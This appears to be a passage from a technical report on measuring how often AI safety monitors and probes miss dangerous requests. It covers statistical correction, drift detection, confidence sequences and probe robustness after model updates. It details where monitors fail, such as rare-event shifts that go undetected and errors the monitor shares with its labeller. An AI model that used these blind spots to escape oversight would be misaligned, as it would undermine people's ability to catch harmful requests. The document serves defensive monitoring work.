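Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ is guaranteed to improve on human labels alone only in the limit of many human labels, although Angelopoulos and colleagues claimed that it always does. The service has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels, and errors in λ add variance. For Gaussian data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between human and model labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels.

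That threshold is easy to meet, but the threshold for rare events is harder. For the 0.1% share, Mani and colleagues' general formula implies that PPI++ needs more than about 3,300 human labels to beat using those labels alone. A sample of that size contains, on average, three requests that both the person and the model label dangerous.

The reported interval can also be too narrow. The usual version of PPI++ estimates λ and the variance from the same labels, so its interval is always narrower than one from human labels alone, even when the estimate's true error is larger. In Mani and colleagues' test on protein data, with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the interval contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting largely fixed this by estimating λ on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, and then swapping the halves.

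Even without tuning, PPI can go wrong on rare events. Suppose people label 500 requests, again with θ and f at 0.1% and r at 90%. There is a 58% chance that they agree with the model on every one. The average difference between their labels and the model's would then be zero, and so would its estimated variance, so the service would report the model's uncorrected 0.19% with almost no margin of error. But the exact binomial upper bound on the rate of disagreement is 0.6%, so the true share of dangerous requests could be as high as 0.8%. If people found no dangerous requests in the same sample, their labels alone would give an upper bound of 0.6%.

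The human labels used in the correction must also be new to the labelling model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that intervals become too narrow if the model was trained on those labels. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), where a tenth of the items had labels and the predictor was fitted to those same labels, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 58% of the time. A service that uses human labels to improve its labelling prompt should therefore use different ones for the correction.

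Related items cause an even larger error. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested the method on video frames from the same broadcasts. Intervals that treated the frames as independent contained the true value in 25% to 54% of runs. Intervals that accounted for the grouping contained it in 93% to 95% of runs in all but one setting. A chat service would have the same problem with turns from the same conversation.

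### Pinterest's daily measurement

Dobi and colleagues' system at Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It chooses items using the score-weighted sampling described earlier, and a multimodal language model labels them. The model receives the images or video frames, the text and an expert-reviewed policy description, and returns a label, a reason and a confidence. This takes about a fifteenth of the time of human review alone and costs less than a tenth as much.

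Before Pinterest launches a measurement for a policy, the model's labels must come close enough to both policy experts' labels on a set of items and the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random subsample of each day's items, and the company periodically repeats the expert test on new items. The daily subsample comes from the same weighted design as the measurement, which matters because the measurement counts views and f could be higher on widely viewed items.

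Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected share. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest weekly change the measurement should detect. In typical configurations, that change is 5% to 6.5% of the average.

The rule is sensible for following trends, since a constant bias doesn't create a false trend. But checking the first condition takes many items when violations are rare. At a measured share of 0.1%, f would have to be below 0.01%, and showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harmless items with no false positives. Pinterest keeps its measured shares confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its checks are large enough.

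False positives inflate the measured share of a rare violation, so Pinterest treats a sudden increase as suspect. It reruns the labelling on the same items, and experts review the positives that most affect the estimate.

### Human reviewers who disagree

PPI corrects the model towards the labels human reviewers would give, so it also reproduces their mistakes. Dobi and colleagues compared labels from trained reviewers who were not policy experts with labels that experts had settled. For one policy, recall was 3.3 percentage points higher with a majority vote of three reviewers than with a single review, and the false-positive rate was 1.9 points lower. For a second policy, the differences were 2.8 and 1.3 points.

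Three reviewers also seem to make some of the same mistakes. On the first policy, two language models had false-positive rates 2.7 points below that of a single review, so the single review's rate must have been at least 2.7%. If reviewers erred independently at that rate, a majority vote of three would lower it by about 2.5 points, rather than the observed 1.9. Voting can't remove errors that most reviewers share, such as those caused by a policy that is unclear about a borderline case.

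At a base rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 2.7% on ordinary traffic would mean 27 false positives for every dangerous request. The rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower, since a test set for reviewers is likely to contain many difficult items, but the service can't assume it is zero. Having an expert check every request the reviewer labels dangerous is a safeguard that takes little work, because there are so few of them, but it doesn't recover dangerous requests that the reviewer missed.

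### Errors shared by the monitor and the labeller

The same safeguard works for a model's labels. In the July example, people could read all 1,170 unflagged requests that the model labeled dangerous and find 180 of the 200 misses. Random sampling finds about one miss per 5,000 labels. People would still need to estimate how many misses the model labeled safe.

The answer depends on whether the labeller and the probe fail on the same requests. Suppose the labeller recognises 900 of the 1,000 dangerous requests and has no false positives.

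| Where the labeller's 100 errors fall | Dangerous requests it finds among flagged | Among unflagged | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 720 | 180 | 20% |
| All on requests that the probe missed | 800 | 100 | 11% |

The labeller's overall recall is 90% in both rows. A Rogan–Gladen correction using that recall scales both counts equally, so the second estimate stays at 11%. To correct it, the service would need the labeller's recall among unflagged requests, which is only 50%. PPI is still unbiased, but only because its random human sample can include requests that both models missed. If such requests are rare, the sample will probably contain none of them.

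A probe and the model that labels its test data are likely to share errors when the probe reads that model's activations or was trained on its labels. A labeller from another company may help less than one would hope. In Fiedler's biology test, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3, so Gemma 4 and Gemma 3 being from the same family can't fully explain the difference. However, the test used exam questions, not dangerous requests.

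### When nobody may read the requests

Contracts or privacy rules may forbid people from reading July's requests. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests whether a second model can predict if a guard model's decision was correct. The second model receives the request and the decision, and learns only from labelled public data. The paper uses 13 data sets of attacks and harmless requests, and each test is on one that the second model wasn't trained on. The table gives the share of guard decisions that the best version of each approach judged correctly. Trusting every decision would give a score equal to the guard model's accuracy.

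| Guard model | Its accuracy | Prompted GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned model | Small network on text embeddings | Small network on noisy fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% | 72% |

The fingerprints are for services where not even a model may read the text. They reduce each request to a string of bits with added noise and lose most of the useful information.

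The predictions are better for ranking decisions than for estimating an error rate. Among the approaches that give probabilities, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct decisions was at least 21 percentage points. Different approaches also failed on some of the same data sets. Yet the best rankings could pick out a group of 24% to 36% of decisions in which at most 10% were wrong. Faulkner and colleagues therefore suggest accepting the decisions with high scores and, where privacy rules allow, sending the rest to a stronger automated evaluator.

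Judging whether a yes-or-no decision is correct amounts to labelling the request. GPT-5.4 therefore mislabelled 16% to 21% of requests in these difficult data sets, an error rate far too high for measuring a monitor that is wrong on 5% of requests. Without human labels from July, the service can't measure GPT-5.4's errors on July's requests, so neither the Rogan–Gladen formula nor PPI can correct GPT-5.4's count.

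## How long does an error estimate stay valid?

An audit's error estimate applies only to the period it sampled. If the service labels a random sample of July's requests, its bound on the error rate holds for July. Using the same bound in August assumes that the error rate hasn't changed, which can't be checked with July's labels. When users adapt to the monitor, future requests no longer resemble the sampled ones.

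The service could label a random sample of requests every week and pool the recent weeks. Including older labels makes the estimate more precise but also more out of date. Suppose it labels 100 requests a week, and the error rate, now around 5%, rises by a quarter of a percentage point each week. One week's labels give an estimate with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Pooling half a year's labels reduces this to 0.4 points, but their average is 3.1 points below the current rate. Pooling six weeks gives the smallest total error, typically 1.1 points. If the error rate changes faster, it is better to pool fewer weeks, but the service doesn't know the speed of the drift in advance.

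### Labels needed to notice a change

Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates in two periods and p̄ their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the service needs about

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

labels from each period.

| Change in error rate | Labels needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 8,158 |
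| 5% to 7.5% | 1,471 |
| 5% to 10% | 435 |
| 20% to 30% | 294 |

At 100 labels a week, the service needs more than four weeks of labels after the change to confirm that its error rate has doubled from 5% to 10%. If it knows the old rate precisely from a large test set, 185 new labels are enough. A miss rate is measured only on dangerous requests, so at a base rate of 0.1%, the comparison in the last row requires about 294,000 random requests from each period.

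### Why weekly checks need a different interval

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at the data. If the service updates its interval every week and reacts the first time the interval excludes the old error rate, each update adds another chance of a false alarm. Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* reports that repeating a 5% test on accumulating data has a 14% chance of at least one false positive with five looks, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty, which is about a year of weekly checks. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain. Testing each week's labels separately raises the chance further, to 93% over 52 independent tests.

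A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that holds at every look. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate lies inside all of them at once, so the service can check as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. One way to build a confidence sequence uses a test martingale, the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against a claim. Take the claim that the error rate is 5%. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each label Z (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) changes it to

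W_t = W_{t−1} · (1 + λ_t (Z_t − 0.05))

The stake λ_t may depend on earlier labels but not on the current one. If the claim is true, the gambler's wealth doesn't grow on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

P(W_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ

The service can therefore reject the claim at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20. It gets the confidence sequence by running the same bet against every possible error rate and keeping the rates it hasn't rejected.

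With a stake of about 1.05, each error doubles the gambler's wealth and each correct classification reduces it by about 5%. If the true error rate is 10%, wealth grows by about 2% per label and reaches 20 after roughly 145 labels. If the true rate is 6%, wealth shrinks, so this stake will usually miss a rise this small. Practical methods adjust the stake using earlier labels.

A bet that started long ago also reacts slowly to a rise in error. After 1,000 labels at a true rate of 5%, the gambler's wealth is typically below a ten-millionth of its starting value. If the rate then doubles, it takes about 810 more labels for the wealth to return to 1. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes starting a new test at every label and raising an alarm when any of them rejects. The average number of labels before a false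 alarm is then at least 1/δ, which is only 20 at δ = 5%. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000, each test must reject only when its wealth reaches 10,000, which takes about 446 labels in the example. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes another method, which also uses confidence sequences that run backwards from the latest data. On average, it detects larger rises in error sooner.

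### Tracking whether errors have become more common

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a full alarm system from these tools. It compares the deployed classifier's error with its error on the source, and ignores any increase smaller than a tolerance that the user picks:

1. From labelled source examples, calculate an upper bound U on the source error that holds with probability 1 − δ_S.
2. After each new target label, calculate a lower bound L_t on the target error, from a confidence sequence that holds with probability 1 − δ_T.
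3. Raise an alarm when L_t exceeds U plus the tolerance.

Under any kind of shift, if the error hasn't risen by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. Labels can arrive late or in batches, and the user can compare the error with a fixed limit, such as a 10% miss rate, instead of the source error.

The system doesn't raise an alarm for small increases in error. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 source labels and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. With that many labels, U was about 2.5 points above the observed source error, so the lower bound on the target error had to be about 7.5 points above it to cause an alarm. They also ran a test on corrupted images of handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the corruptions they show, only moving the digit within the image, which looks the least harmful to a person, consistently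 caused alarms.

When the target keeps changing, the guarantee applies to the running risk, which is the average error since monitoring began. This average can hide a recent change. Suppose the error stays at 5% for 10,000 labels and then doubles to 10%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the running risk doesn't cross the limit until another 6,667 labels have arrived, and the alarm comes later still. To detect recent changes, a service should restart the test regularly and divide its false-alarm budget among the restarts.

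Model-generated labels can shorten the delay a little. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds prediction-powered inference to Podkopaev and Ramdas's system. The method keeps the system's false-alarm guarantee however accurate the labelling model is. At each step, the method receives one example with a true label and 15 without. The table gives the step at which the running risk crossed the limit and the approximate steps at which the two versions raised an alarm.

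| Task | Limit crossed | Alarm, true labels only | Alarm, with model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model answering questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |
| Image classifier | 600 | 800 | 760 |

The model's labels shortened the delay by 12% in the first task and 20% in the second. A better labelling model shortens the delay more. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest. Zhang and colleagues normally allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, so delays should be longer for a service with a stricter limit. A version without any true labels never raised an alarm in the image test.

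### Detecting a shift without measuring harm

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. It needs no labels, so a service can run it on all of its traffic. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores. Its statistic is the largest gap between the shares of each set that fall below any given score:

D = max over s of |F_new(s) − F_old(s)|

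With n scores in each set, the usual 5% limit for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is about 1.36√(2/n). Other tests, such as maximum mean discrepancy, compare whole activation vectors, so they can detect shifts that leave the scores unchanged.

A shift in the scores may have little to do with the miss rate. Suppose the earlier Gaussian probe's scores for harmless requests fall by half a standard deviation. False alarms become rarer and the miss rate doesn't change, but D is about 0.2, so the test typically detects the shift with around 95 requests in each set. If the harmless scores instead stay the same but the probe can no longer detect any dangerous requests, the miss rate rises to 100%. Yet if 0.1% of requests are dangerous, D can't exceed 0.001, and the test would need about 3.7 million requests in each set to detect the change.

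*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a KS monitor on four safety classifiers. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor detected the shift and raised no false alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With 100 scores, the average detection delay was 39.7 prompts.

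These results describe an extreme change, from no harmful prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with a smaller change, the KS monitor detected shifted prompts at least 80% of the time only once they made up 20% of traffic. A cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small deviations over a long period, reached that rate at 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Both levels are far above a base rate of 0.1%. Variety among harmless prompts also causes false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% for the one classifier tested.

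Test martingales have the same limitation if they test for any change instead of a rise in errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested conformal test martingales, which measure evidence against the claim that all the data come from one distribution. These behaved similarly under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one, even though they used true labels. They also missed a harmful shift that was already present when monitoring began, because there was no earlier data to compare it with.

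Detectron is a method for detecting shifts that could cause errors. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on its training data but disagree with it on a small batch of new inputs. If they disagree with it more often on the new inputs than on an equally large batch of fresh source inputs, the training data leave the correct labels of the new inputs uncertain, though the deployed classifier may still get them right. Detectron also has trouble with rare dangers, because if 0.1% of requests are dangerous, a random batch of 50 has a 95% chance of containing none.

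### Moving the threshold after a shift

A service could also adjust the monitor's threshold continually. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the service wants a miss rate of α. After each labelled dangerous request, it changes the threshold c by a simple rule:

c_new = c − η(miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the request raised no alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. A miss lowers the threshold a lot and a catch raises it slightly. Adding up the changes over T requests gives

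average miss rate − α = (c_first − c_last) / (ηT)

The threshold can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the average miss rate approaches α under any kind of shift. The rule is a simplified form of a method by Gibbs and Candès (2021). With η = 0.05, the average miss rate is guaranteed to be within 21 percentage points of α after 100 labelled dangerous requests, and within 2.1 points after 1,000. The guarantee applies only to the average, so the miss rate could be high one month and low the next.

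The rule also requires labels for dangerous requests that the monitor missed. If reviewers read only flagged requests, every dangerous request they label is one the monitor caught, so the threshold keeps rising and the monitor misses more and more.

Leong tried to adapt safety classifiers without new labels. An adapted classifier returns a set of possible labels, and the aim is for 90% of the sets to include the correct one. After an alarm, the method applies importance weighting to the old calibration examples, using weights from a second classifier that separates old activations from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, the separation was so complete that every calibration example received the same minimum weight, and the method changed almost nothing. With Llama Guard 3, the share of correct sets fell from 89% to 54% on public jailbreak prompts, and adaptation raised it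 only to 56%. Because the weights were equal, the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which a developer could easily mistake for success.

Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions before reweighting raised the share for Llama Guard 3 to 88.5%. But Leong's calibration examples were all harmless and the shifted examples were all harmful, which violates the reweighting's assumption of covariate shift. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the method would work on real traffic.

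### When the monitored model changes

A probe's error can also change when the developer updates the language model whose activations the probe reads. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that a tiny change in a model's activations can reduce a toxicity classifier's performance to chance. They scaled each activation vector to length 1 and added random noise with σ = 0.02, which they describe as a rotation of about 1°. The classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, while its average confidence fell by only 14%.

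The noise was much larger than that description suggests. In Sahoo and colleagues' formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and the vectors had 896 coordinates. The total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, or 60% of the vector's length, which rotates the vector by about 31°. They also report a collapse when they moved every vector by the same amount in the same direction. This is hard to explain because such a shift changes all scores almost equally, so it should hardly affect the AUROC.

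Sahoo and colleagues didn't test a real model update, and they caution that real updates may change activations differently. An update could still break a probe, but the experiment doesn't show how likely that is. They recommend retraining the classifier after every update, which is sensible even without their result, because nothing guarantees that the new model uses the same directions for the same concepts.

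Changes in how the same model runs matter much less. Processing requests in batches of a different size, or storing numbers with different precision, changes the rounding errors in the activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this effect on 768 sentiment and spam probes in three language models. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size typically moved the activations by about 1% of their length, compared with 60% in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment. For probes that read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of classifications changed.

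Probes that read generated text are less stable, because a rounding error can change which word the model writes next. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of classifications changed, with a rate of 12.9% where the two runs had produced different text and 0.15% where the text appeared to match. The changes went in both directions about equally often, so the AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points. A service can therefore keep its error estimate after a change that introduces such rounding errors, but it may not be able to reproduce every alarm. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they run at low false-alarm rates on harder data.

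Some probes can work on a different model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred fixed reference examples. Any model can process the same examples, so a probe trained on one model's angles can work on another's without new labels. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' margin over chance in AUROC. On one safety data set, the AUROC fell from 94.9% to 86.4% even with the method's best way of choosing the source model. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, the miss rate at a 1% false-alarm rate would rise from 51% to 78%. They also found that transfer can fail even when the new model's activations still contain the necessary information, so the service has to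 test a transferred probe before relying on it.

This test needs no new labels if the monitor reads requests, because whether a request is dangerous under the policy doesn't depend on the language model. The service can run its stored labelled requests through the new model and count the monitor's errors. Comparing both versions on the same requests also needs less data than comparing two periods. If an update raises the error rate from 5% to 10% only by adding new errors, about 160 stored requests give an 80% chance of detecting it, instead of 435 in each period. The result describes the old traffic, so the service still needs fresh labels to detect changes in the requests. A monitor that reads the model's answers does need new labels for this test, because the updated model will write different answers.
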